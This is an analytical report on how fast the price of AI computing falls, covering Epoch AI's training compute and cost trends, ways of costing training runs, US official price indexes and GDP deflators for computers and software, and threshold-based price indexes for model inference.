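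Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the largest of their day, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Dividing 5 by 3.5 gives 1.43, so a dollar bought about 43% more training compute each year, and the price of a FLOP fell 30% a year. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute and lower prices for 22%. Five years at these rates would multiply training compute by 3,125, with developers spending 525 times as much and each dollar buying about six times as much compute.

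### Matching the models and the years

Dividing the compute trend by the cost trend is valid only if both cover the same models and years. The compute trend follows the five largest language models, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year. Epoch AI's dashboard doesn't give a starting year or set of models for the cost trend. If cost did grow 3.5-fold a year, the ends of the compute interval imply that computation per dollar grew 14% or 71% a year, which makes the price share 10% or 30%. Uncertainty in the cost trend would widen that range.

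The 3.5-fold figure has replaced a much lower one. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, and found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Its data stopped at the end of 2023 and included systems for vision and games. The title of a later data page by Cottier and Rahman (2024), *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, implies growth of 2.8-fold a year.

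Epoch AI has since extended the list of costs to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. It estimates that Grok 4's training run cost $500 million in 2023 dollars, compared with $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4 would have brought the cost to about $300 million by then, and growth of 3.5-fold to about $730 million. The 2.4-fold trend is out of date, but 3.5-fold may be too steep for the most expensive runs.

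The same list allows a check with matching models. It puts GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and a cost of $2 million, and Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Between the two models, computation per dollar rose about 6.5-fold in 5.1 years, or 44% a year.

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in cost per year | Implied growth in computation per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5×, frontier language models since 2020 | 3.5×, Epoch AI's current figure | 1.43× |
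| 5×, frontier language models since 2020 | 2.8×, Cottier and Rahman's title | 1.77× |
| 5×, frontier language models since 2020 | 2.4×, Cottier and colleagues, all kinds of model since 2016 | 2.08× |
| 4.2×, GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 2.9×, GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 1.44× |

Pairing the current compute trend with the 2024 cost trend would roughly double the contribution of price, from 36 log points to 73, only because the two trends cover different models and years.

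The close agreement between the first and last rows is partly luck. Epoch AI rounds most costs to one significant figure, and that rounding alone leaves a range of 34% to 54% a year for the GPT-3 to Grok 4 comparison. The choice of endpoints matters even more. Training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $30 million, which is about 1.7 times as much computation per dollar as Grok 4. Comparing those two models would suggest that computing became more expensive. The reason is probably again Nvidia's profit margin, which Google avoids by training on its own chips. Cottier and colleagues valued those chips at about $5,000 each, between the estimated manufacturing cost and the price of an equivalent GPU.

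Computation per dollar grew about 36% a year, based on a line fitted to 20 language models on the list that developers other than Google have released since 2020. The fit excludes LUKE, a small academic model whose listed cost of $4,000 implies 4.5 times as much computation per dollar as Grok 4 got five years later. Including LUKE lowers the estimate to 19%. Growth of 1.4-fold a year is a reasonable figure for frontier language models, but the estimate isn't precise enough for a second decimal place to mean much. These costs are in 2023 dollars, so the annual gain per current dollar is a few percentage points lower.

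### Chips, speed and time

Training compute can also be split without using any prices:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × length of run × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at around 30% to 50% for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Epoch AI estimated the growth of the first three factors for models that have ranked among the ten largest since 2018:

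| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Log points per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | 52 |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | 43 |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | 34 |

More chips account for about 41% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. The median estimates for the three factors multiply to 3.65-fold a year, which is lower than Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.17-fold (3.74 to 4.62) for training compute. Most of the gap comes from missing data. Some developers disclose the number of chips and others the length of the run, so each trend is based on a different group of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year. Utilisation may have risen about 10% a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models and left it out of the split.

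Chip speed grew 41% a year and computation per dollar 43%, but these measure different things. The move from Nvidia's A100 to the H100, for example, raised performance per chip by about 220% but performance per dollar by only about 28% at 2023 prices. For a training run,

computation per dollar = peak speed per chip × utilisation / cost of a chip-hour.

With speed growing 1.41-fold, utilisation 1.1-fold and computation per dollar 1.43-fold a year, the cost of a chip-hour would have risen about 8% a year. This reconciliation is rough because the physical trends start two years before the 5-fold compute trend.

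That formula leaves out the number of chips and the length of the run because both belong to spending. Ten thousand chips at $2 an hour each cost $48 million for 100 days. Running them for 150 days costs $72 million and provides 50% more computation, so computation per dollar stays the same. Longer runs account for a third of the physical growth but contribute nothing to the price term. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also attributes about a third of growth since 2020 to longer runs, which can't keep getting longer indefinitely.

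If an analyst counts the purchase price of the cluster as the cost of the run, a run that lasts 50% longer looks like a fall in price, because the same chips do 50% more computation for the same money. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times their estimate for the run itself. The purchase price is still useful for working out who can afford to build such a cluster.

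### How to cost a training run

Cottier and colleagues charge a run for the value that its chips lose while it lasts, plus electricity. This is the amortised cost. They assume that a chip's value falls by a factor of 1.38 each year, the rate at which GPU performance per dollar had been growing. The calculation is

value at start = purchase cost / 1.38^(age in years)

hardware cost of run ≈ value at start × 0.32 × chip-hours / 8,760,

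where 0.32 is the natural logarithm of 1.38 and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies this by 1.66 and networking by another 1.23, for a total of about $30,600. Two years later the installed chip is worth about $16,100, and an hour's use costs 59 cents before electricity.

The simpler method multiplies chip-hours by a cloud provider's rental price. Cottier and colleagues generally used the rate for a three-year commitment, since large customers negotiate discounts from public list prices.

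Training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model from 2022, took 1.16 million A100-hours. Cottier and colleagues priced this at $0.8 million by the amortised method and $1.99 million at cloud rates, while the project's grant and energy records suggest about $1.2 million. For Meta's OPT-175B, the two methods gave $0.7 million and $1.5 million, compared with an estimate of $1.98 million based on the developers' logbook. The amortised estimate was too low in both cases, though two models are a small sample.

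Cloud estimates were on average about twice as high as amortised ones. A rental price has to cover the provider's buildings, staff, idle hours and profit, which the amortised method leaves out. These costs are substantial. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a May 2026 estimate that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre.

The two methods still give almost the same growth, 2.4-fold a year for amortised cost and 2.5-fold for cloud prices. If every cloud estimate were twice the amortised one, both would grow at the same rate, because the factor of two cancels when one year's cost is divided by another's. The growth rates differ if the ratio changes. For example, if the rental premium fell from 100% of the amortised cost to 50% over five years, 2.4-fold annual growth in the amortised cost would appear as about 2.3-fold growth at cloud prices.

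Varying the depreciation rate within reasonable limits changed the costs by 10% to 15% and barely affected their growth. The treatment of Google's chips had a much larger effect. Without the models that ran on them, amortised costs grew 3.0-fold a year.

Cottier and colleagues consider the cost of an individual run accurate only to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs. Computation per dollar can be more reliable, because an error in chip-hours cancels out when the analyst uses the same estimate to calculate both cost and compute. But the ratio may also contain little new evidence. Where the chip-hours are unknown, Cottier and colleagues can calculate them from training compute and an assumed utilisation, so the resulting computation per dollar depends entirely on the chip's specifications, its price and the assumed utilisation.

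Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* converted compute into dollars with an older method, based on the general trend in GPU price-performance. Dividing compute by these costs is circular, because it only returns the trend used to calculate them.

Computation per dollar is also not directly comparable with the chip price index. Chips make up only 44% of hardware and energy costs on average in the 2024 study, and a run often uses chips that the developer bought a year or two earlier. Epoch AI also adjusts its chip index, but not its count of training FLOP, for the length of the numbers. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training on the same H100s could therefore get up to twice as many FLOP per dollar with no change in the chip index.

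### What the final run leaves out

Better utilisation lowers the price of a FLOP even if chip prices don't change. An increase from 30% to 50% raises computation per dollar by two-thirds. This improvement comes from the developer's engineers, not from cheaper hardware, so an analyst who wants to distinguish the two needs a separate term for utilisation.

Experiments and failed runs raise the cost of a model without adding to the compute of its final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total development compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. For OPT-175B, the developers put total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. For GPT-4, counting development raises the amortised hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million. If this multiplier were constant, it would not affect growth, but nobody has shown that it is.

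For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, pay for research and engineering staff, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of development cost. Energy made up 2% to 6%. A price index for compute is wrong for salaries, which have not been falling 30% a year.

Final training runs can be a small part of a company's compute spending, as OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. The $5 billion includes $2 billion for research compute that is partly a guess. Press reports gave $1 billion as the 2024 share of a research compute cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI doubled it by assuming two years.

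For GPT-4.5, the largest model in the period, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of $390 million. With every input at the top of its range and 40% utilisation for the other models, the final runs cost about $1.7 billion in total, a third of the research and development bill. Most of that bill probably went to experiments and unreleased models, so growth in the cost of final runs may be a poor guide to growth in a company's compute spending.

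### One company's compute bill

In November 2026, Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, up from $433 million in 2023. Spending at OpenAI grew about 3-fold a year. To turn these rates into growth in compute, an analyst has to choose a price change:

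| Assumed change in the price of compute | Anthropic, spending up 4× | OpenAI, spending up 3× |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 4.0× | 3.0× |
| Down 23% a year, as Korinek and McKelvey estimate for US compute in 2025 | 5.2× | 3.9× |
| Down 31% a year, as in Epoch AI's chip index in current dollars | 5.8× | 4.4× |

The 23% fall is probably the better match, because a company pays for old chips as well as new ones, but that figure covers only one year. The data behind the 31% fall end in 2025, before memory prices rose. A company that signed its rental contracts in 2024 may also still be paying 2024 prices. For Anthropic, an estimate of 4-fold to 6-fold annual growth in real compute is about as precise as the evidence allows.

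OpenAI discloses the power capacity of its data centres, which provides a physical check on its compute spending. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure, 1.9 gigawatts, to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, which implies that it spent roughly $17 billion in 2025. If capacity tripled during 2025, it averaged about 1 million H100-equivalents, each costing about $1.85 per hour. That is close to the $2 that Epoch AI treats as typical for renting an H100. The check is loose because the conversion from power to computing depends on which chips OpenAI has, but it suggests that the spending and capacity figures are not wildly inconsistent.

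Annualising a single quarter is risky when a company is growing this quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first six months of the year, so Anthropic spent more in the third quarter than in the whole first half. The jump may reflect large new contracts starting together, in which case four times the quarterly figure would be a poor guide to the following year's spending. The category also includes infrastructure other than chips.

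The weakest step is estimating how much of the spending on compute went to training. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, so research and development took 60%. If that share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, spending on research and development compute had grown about 4.8-fold a year since 2025. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for that quarter, nearly four times what Anthropic had expected for all of 2025, so serving customers may well have taken a larger share of the compute. If the research and development share had fallen to 40%, the growth rate would be 3.4-fold a year. The difference between these two growth rates is about as large as the whole correction for falling chip prices.

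## What official price statistics record for AI hardware

According to official US statistics, a computer of constant quality cost about the same in 2025 as in 2023. Epoch AI's chip index, the source of the 31% annual fall applied above to Anthropic's compute bill, implies that the price of computing performance more than halved over those two years. Estimates of "real" US investment in computers depend on which of these price measures is used.

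The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects prices, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses them to adjust the spending that makes up gross domestic product (GDP) for price changes. BEA's *Gross domestic purchases* includes an annual price index for the computers that US households, businesses and governments buy. The index, set to 100 for 2017, was 96.1 in 2023, 95.1 in 2024 and 95.3 in 2025.

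### How the agencies price computers, chips and software

BLS publishes separate indexes for consumer prices, the prices US producers receive and import prices. BEA matches each kind of spending with the index that seems closest. For business investment in computers, it mostly uses the producer and import price indexes.

For the consumer price index, BLS normally tracks the price of the same item until shops stop selling it. According to BLS's *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*, this rule would soon leave price collectors with only the worst computers on sale, so since 2000 they have regularly switched to newer models of the same class (economy, mainstream or high-end). Analysts then adjust for quality by subtracting the value of any improvements, which they estimate from the market prices of parts such as processors, memory and video cards. If a new laptop costs $60 more than the old one,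 and its extra memory is worth $50, only $10 counts as a price increase.

This method values an improvement by the cost of the parts, which can differ greatly from the gain in performance. Nvidia's GB300 has about 3.8 times the bit-operations of an H100 and cost about $42,000 in 2025, compared with $26,000 for the H100. A statistician who valued the better chip at its market price would treat the extra $16,000 as payment for quality and find no change in price. By Epoch AI's method, the price of performance is 57% lower. BLS uses part prices for household computers and not for AI servers, but the example shows that two reasonable methods can give very different results for the same pair of chips.

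*How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) provides the best-known evidence of a problem with official processor prices. In the official producer price index, microprocessor prices had nearly stopped falling, although the chips were still improving quickly. BLS used a matched-model index, which tracks the price of the same chip over time, but during the 2000s Intel had largely stopped cutting the prices of old chips when better ones arrived. A hedonic index fell by more than 40% a year around 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell by single-digit percentages.

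A matched-model index would miss most of the recent improvement in AI chips for the same reason. But the 40% figure from Byrne, Oliner and Sichel can't be used as an estimate of today's error, because they studied desktop processors from more than a decade ago and BLS has since revised its methods.

Official statistics adjust software prices for quality less than they adjust computer prices. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, point out that BLS makes no explicit quality adjustment to its consumer software index, and that BEA uses this index unchanged.

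Official computer prices used to fall as fast as AI chip prices do now. BEA's *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers (chain-type price index)* fell by more than 20% a year in every quarter from 1996 to 1998. Between 2017 and 2025 it fell by less than 5% in total. Some of the slowdown must be real, since ordinary computers no longer improve as they did in the 1990s, but Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's results suggest that part of it comes from the method used to measure prices.

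### One spending series, three deflators

US businesses spent $149.1 billion on computers and peripheral equipment in 2023 and $270.7 billion in 2025, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment*. BEA deflates this spending with a separate price index for business purchases, which rose from 101.8 to 103.7, according to its *Private fixed investment, chained price index*. The table compares this index with the broader computer index and with Epoch AI's figure for performance per dollar, which grew 45% a year in current dollars.

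| Deflator | Price change, 2023 to 2025 | 2025 spending at 2023 prices | Real growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (nominal) | – | $270.7bn | 1.82× |
| BEA, business investment in computers | +1.9% | $265.7bn | 1.78× |
| BEA, all domestic purchases of computers | −0.9% | $273.1bn | 1.83× |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | −52% | $569bn | 3.82× |

With performance per dollar as the deflator, real investment in 2025 is 2.1 times as large as with BEA's broader index.

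In the first quarter of 2026, nominal investment in computers was 73.3% higher than a year earlier, according to BEA, while real investment was 65.4% higher, according to its *Real gross private domestic investment*. Epoch AI writes in a note on AI's share of GDP that real growth in this category is larger than nominal growth because chips and servers keep improving, which is true with a performance deflator but not in the official series.

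Neither deflator suits the whole category, which includes office laptops, printers and storage. Their performance per dollar has not doubled in two years. Even an AI server contains parts that improve more slowly than its processors. To isolate AI spending, Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computers' share of GDP and attributes anything above it to AI. This works only if spending on other computers has stayed on that trend, and companies may have cut it to pay for AI.

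Suppose that businesses spent $120 billion on ordinary computers in both years, at unchanged prices, and that their spending on AI servers rose from $30 billion to $150 billion while the price of those servers halved. The totals, $150 billion and $270 billion, are close to the actual ones. In the second year, businesses bought the same number of ordinary computers and ten times as many AI servers, adjusted for quality. How much did real investment grow?

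At first-year prices, purchases rose from $150 billion to $420 billion, or 2.8-fold. At second-year prices, the first year's purchases would have cost $135 billion, so growth was 2.0-fold. BEA uses a Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two results, which gives about 2.4-fold growth. That is well above the official 1.8-fold and well below the 3.8-fold from applying chip prices to everything. The $120 billion is a guess, but some such split is necessary before applying a chip index to this series.

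### Why chained series don't add up

BEA calculates a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring periods and links the results into a chain. It then converts the chain into "chained 2017 dollars" by scaling it to match actual spending in 2017. Changing the weights every period keeps old prices from distorting recent growth, but it also means that the parts of a chained series generally don't sum to the total.

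In the example, with the first year as the reference year, total real investment in the second year is $150 billion × 2.37, or $355 billion. Calculated separately, real investment is $300 billion for AI servers and $120 billion for ordinary computers, which adds up to $420 billion. BEA's tables include a balancing item for such gaps, labeled "Residual" in DBnomics' copy of one of them, *Table 9.2U. Final Sales of Domestic Computers*. In the example, the residual would be minus $65 billion.

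For the same reason, dividing one chained series by another doesn't give a share. Doing so would put AI servers at 85% of real computer investment and ordinary computers at 34%, which adds up to 119%. The actual share of AI servers is 56%, or $150 billion of the $270 billion in current dollars. Statements about AI's share of investment or GDP should therefore use nominal figures.

Using one year's prices throughout would make the components add up to the total again, but it would give absurd results over long periods. BEA puts the computer price index at 23,267 in 1978. At 1978 prices, the $270.7 billion that businesses spent in 2025 would be worth about $66 trillion, more than twice US GDP. The spending series goes back to 1959, but BEA's *Real Private Fixed Investment in Equipment* gives computer investment in chained dollars only from 2007, presumably because the figures become less meaningful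 further from 2017.

To find out how much computers added to growth or inflation, an analyst needs a contribution, which weights each component's change by its share of nominal spending. Barbarino and colleagues use an approximation for prices:

contribution ≈ average of the two periods' spending shares × ln(new price / old price).

Consumer software and accessories made up 5.1% of spending on core goods (goods other than food and energy), and their prices rose at an annual rate of 73% between November 2025 and March 2026. The formula gives 5.1% × 0.549, or 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying 5.1% by 73% gives 3.7 points, which is too high for the same reason that subtracting percentages fails in the Fisher relation.

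### What AI investment adds to GDP

GDP counts a chip as investment when a business buys it to use in production. If a cloud company buys chips and rents them to an AI developer, the purchase is investment. The rent is an intermediate cost for the developer (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*). Adding Anthropic's compute bill to Amazon's or Google's capital spending could therefore count the same chips twice, because much of the bill may be rent on chips those companies bought.

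GDP measures domestic production, so BEA subtracts imports, and the United States imports most of its AI hardware. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports that three Federal Reserve economists estimate AI-related spending added 0.75 percentage points to annualised GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025, while net imports of computer equipment subtracted 0.61 points, leaving 0.14. In the third quarter of 2026, the contributions of AI-related investment and imports again roughly offset each other, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

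The effect on the level of GDP is also small so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, simulated the buildout with the Federal Reserve's main economic model and found that it had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Adding the stock market boom doubled the effect to 0.6%. The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI, and Furman warns that it is only one model.

Imports also reduce the effect of a bad deflator on GDP. If BEA misses a halving in the price of an imported server, it understates real investment and real imports by the same amount, and the two errors cancel. GDP growth can therefore be roughly right even when the estimate of how much computing equipment the country has acquired is wrong by a factor of two. The investment series and its deflator are better sources on AI hardware than total GDP.

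### Prices turn upward in 2026

After several years of little change, the official computer price index rose about 3.3% in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 13.9%, according to BEA. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) gives an annual rate of 13.1% for "computers and related equipment" in the third quarter, but it doesn't name the index, so this may not be quite the same series. The third-quarter figure comes from the October release and may have changed in November, when BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lowered the overall inflation rate for domestic purchases from 3.0% to 2.7%.

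Narrower indexes give a better idea of where the increases came from. All the changes in this table are over one year.

| Price index | Period | Rise over one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All domestic purchases of computers (BEA) | Q1 2026 | 4.6% |
| Business investment in computers (BEA) | Q1 2026 | 5.0% |
| Imported computers, peripherals and parts (BEA) | Q1 2026 | 7.8% |
| US makers of computers and peripherals (BLS) | February 2026 | 7.8% |
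| US makers of semiconductors and other electronic components (BLS) | April 2026 | 26.0% |

The import index, from BEA's *Imports of goods*, is probably the closest of these to AI servers, which are mostly manufactured and assembled abroad. It rose 5.2% in the first quarter alone, compared with 3.3% for BEA's index of business computer investment. But the import index still mixes servers with laptops and loose parts. The two BLS figures come from *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026). The semiconductor figure was the highest since the data began in 1984, and the computer figure was the highest since 1995.

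Memory is the best-documented cause. AI data centres need large amounts of storage and fast memory, and manufacturers can't expand production quickly. Barbarino and colleagues report that world prices of flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, more than doubled in a year. South Korea has about half the world's capacity for DRAM, the working memory in computers, and about 30% for flash, while the United States has less than 5% of either. The shortage therefore reaches American buyers mainly through imported parts and finished servers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also finds that prices have risen for memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres.

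AI accelerators and the servers that house them both contain memory, so higher memory prices raise the cost of both. The evidence on what buyers pay for accelerators is weaker. In *High-Priced Chips in Warehouses* (2026), Baker attributes part of the rise in Nvidia's annual profits, from just over $4 billion in 2019 to more than $120 billion, to higher prices. Nvidia does earn more on each chip, but the chips are also far more powerful.

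Baker also notes that wholesale prices of computers and components rose by almost a third between September 2021 and September 2026. BEA's price index for business computer investment rose only 6% from 2021 to 2025. Most of the increase Baker reports must therefore be very recent or come from components, and it doesn't show that a server budget buys a third less computing power.

### The record software reading

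Software prices rose too. O'Trakoun reports that prices charged by US publishers of application software were 8.5% higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, the largest rise since that series began in 1998. Consumer prices for "computer software and accessories" rose 14.5%, the most since 1977. Over the preceding 25 years they had fallen about 5% a year.

In their Federal Reserve note, Barbarino and colleagues examine the steepest part of the rise, between November 2025 and March 2026. Prices rose about 20% in those four months, equivalent to 73% a year. The researchers estimate that between a quarter and well over half of the category's contribution to core inflation may be measurement error.

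The first source of error is that BEA deflates spending on software and some online services with a BLS index that also includes flash drives and blank discs. Barbarino and colleagues checked the 20 best-selling flash drives on several shopping sites and found that the average price had risen 69% since November. When flash drives were averaged equally with blank CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs, whose prices had hardly changed, storage media prices rose at an annual rate of 70.6%. By a statistical estimate, these items made up about 30% of the BLS index. Removing their contribution of 21 percentage points lowers the reading from 73% to 52%.

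This correction looks too large. By the note's calculation, the remaining 52 points come from software with a 70% weight, so software prices must have risen at a rate of 74%. An index that excluded storage media would then show 74%, slightly more than the published figure. The note's figure is 52% because it removes the price rise of storage media without reassigning their weight, which amounts to assuming that 30% of BEA's basket had no price change. But online services make up 16% of that basket. If their prices rose 1.9% a year, the average increase in the relevant producer index since the pandemic, the corrected reading would be about 63%, and the mismatch would explain about a seventh of the record reading instead of a quarter.

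The second source is quality. When a subscription adds an AI assistant and its price rises, the index counts the whole increase as inflation, even though the subscription is now worth more. Some of the apparent price increase may also be greater use, since a company that charges a flat fee has to cover the computing cost of every extra question its customers ask.

To estimate the effect, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive versions of three families of AI models on a range of benchmarks. Across 117 comparisons, scores rose by an average of 39.4% over roughly the same four months. If a quarter of that gain reached consumer software, quality rose at an annual rate of 32.6%, and the quality-adjusted price of software rose 31% (1.743 / 1.326) instead of 74%. If half of the gain did, the quality-adjusted price hardly rose.

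The upper end of the note's range therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the benchmark gain consumers received, which nobody has measured. Barbarino and colleagues acknowledge the benchmarks probably give an upper bound. Many buyers in this category want tax software or a video game, and a model that codes better does little for them. The note makes a good case that the official reading is too high, but doesn't establish by how much.

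### Whether AI budgets buy less

Baker reads the 2026 figures as showing that buyers are paying more. If so, AI budgets are buying less than the dollar amounts suggest, and Amazon's $20 billion increase for more expensive memory may have bought no additional computing. Alternatively, the indexes may miss improvements in quality, in which case the true price of computing may still be falling.

Some of the increase is real. A flash drive of a given capacity is the same product in March as it was in November, so missed quality improvements can't explain a 69% rise in its price. The timing also supports Baker. An index that misses the same amount of improvement every year will be too high every year, but that constant error won't make it jump from roughly zero to 13.9%. Missed improvements could explain the jump only if quality had started improving much faster just as memory prices surged.

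But a dollar can buy more computing than a year ago even when there is a real increase in the official index. From 2023 to 2025, the index was almost flat while performance per dollar grew 45% a year. If the index missed as much improvement in 2026, an annual rise of 13.9% would correspond to a fall of about 21% in the price of performance. Buyers would then get about 27% more computing per dollar than a year earlier, a smaller gain than the previous 45% a year.

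The gap between the two measures varied. Until mid-2024, before the move to Blackwell, performance per dollar grew only about 3% a year in current dollars. If 2026 is more like that period, the same official reading means the price of performance rose about 11%. The result depends on how many buyers are moving to a new generation of chips and what they pay for it, neither of which the official index measures.

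A separate test compares growth in spending with growth in computing power. BEA puts business investment in computers at an annual rate of $406 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $254 billion a year earlier. If ordinary computers accounted for $120 billion in both years, spending on AI hardware grew 2.1-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These figures imply that a dollar bought about 17% more computing power than a year earlier. If ordinary computers accounted for $150 billion instead, the gain was about 1%.

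This test is rough because it compares US spending with worldwide sales, and one year's spending growth with a longer trend. It suggests that the gains of 2024 and 2025 have slowed considerably, as the official indexes would lead one to expect, but it provides little evidence that budgets now buy less computing than before.

Better evidence would start with the prices large buyers paid for the same accelerator or server in 2025 and 2026. If those prices rose by more than memory costs can explain, the cause is probably shortages or higher profit margins. Prices and measured performance for the newest chips would show whether better performance is offsetting higher prices. Comparing the computing power US companies installed in 2026 with what they spent on it would show whether a dollar bought more or less than before, without relying on a price index.

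## Measuring the price of a fixed level of AI capability

Instead of buying servers, most companies that use AI pay a developer to run a model for them, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The bill depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. The price of an answer falls when chips get cheaper and when smaller models can do the work of larger ones. A capability deflator, which tracks the price of a fixed level of capability, is meant to capture both effects.

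Published estimates of how fast this price falls range from 7% a year to more than 99%. Most use one of three methods, which can disagree even about a market with only three models. Suppose each model has a test score and a price per million tokens:

| Model | Score | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 40 | $1 | $1 |
| Advanced | 60 | $4 | $4 |
| New | 60 | – | $1 |

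The threshold method tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score. For a score of 60, that price falls from $4 to $1, or 75%. For a score of 40, it doesn't fall, because Basic already cost $1. A matched-model index compares Basic with Basic and Advanced with Advanced, and shows no change at either level. A hedonic regression relates the logarithm of price to the score and the year, and estimates how much less a model with the same score costs in year 2, which is about 33% in this example.

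The threshold result suits a buyer who needs a score of 60 and switches as soon as a cheaper model reaches it, while the matched-model result suits a buyer who never switches. The regression covers the models on offer, including Advanced, which is now badly overpriced. If customers abandon Advanced and the analyst drops it from year 2, the same regression gives a fall of 50%. The measured price fall therefore also depends on how much weight each model gets.

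### The cheapest model above a threshold

Epoch AI applied the threshold method to six benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), using prices up to early 2025. One was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, on which GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023. Each model in the table set a new low price for that score.

| Release | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
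| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these prices gives a 40-fold fall per year, the figure Epoch AI reports. Comparing only the first and last prices gives about 27-fold. Nearly all of the drop came in the first 14 months. A score of 33% is also a low threshold, since guessing on the exam's four-option questions would average 25%.

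The measured price depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. In May 2024 the cheapest model that matched GPT-4 on GPQA cost $0.13 per million tokens. On MMLU, a broader exam, the cheapest match cost $2.19, or 17 times as much. A small model can match a large one on a single test but be a poor substitute for it in other work.

Across all its benchmarks and thresholds, Epoch AI found that prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The 900-fold figure appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA, where the trend line is based on four models released within seven months. The listed price fell about 60-fold over those months, which becomes 900-fold when the trend is extended to a full year. Epoch AI doubted that the fastest declines would last.

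*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the cost per question instead of the price per token, so a model that needs more tokens to reach an answer counts as more expensive. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, puts the fall at 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

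The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. The cost falls 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) at first, but only 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. In their main example, an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. This 725-fold drop is roughly 80-fold a year, in line with the early rate. The slower rate is probably more appropriate for spending on routine work that models could already do in 2023.

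### A deflator for US inference

Korinek and McKelvey turned threshold prices into an index that they could apply to the whole US market. Their data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers. For each tier of models, grouped by measured intelligence, the data include the lowest price for a million tokens of prompt, the text that a user sends. Korinek and McKelvey average the monthly price changes across tiers with a Fisher index and chain the months together. A new top tier enters the index a month after it appears, so its arrival doesn't move the index by itself.

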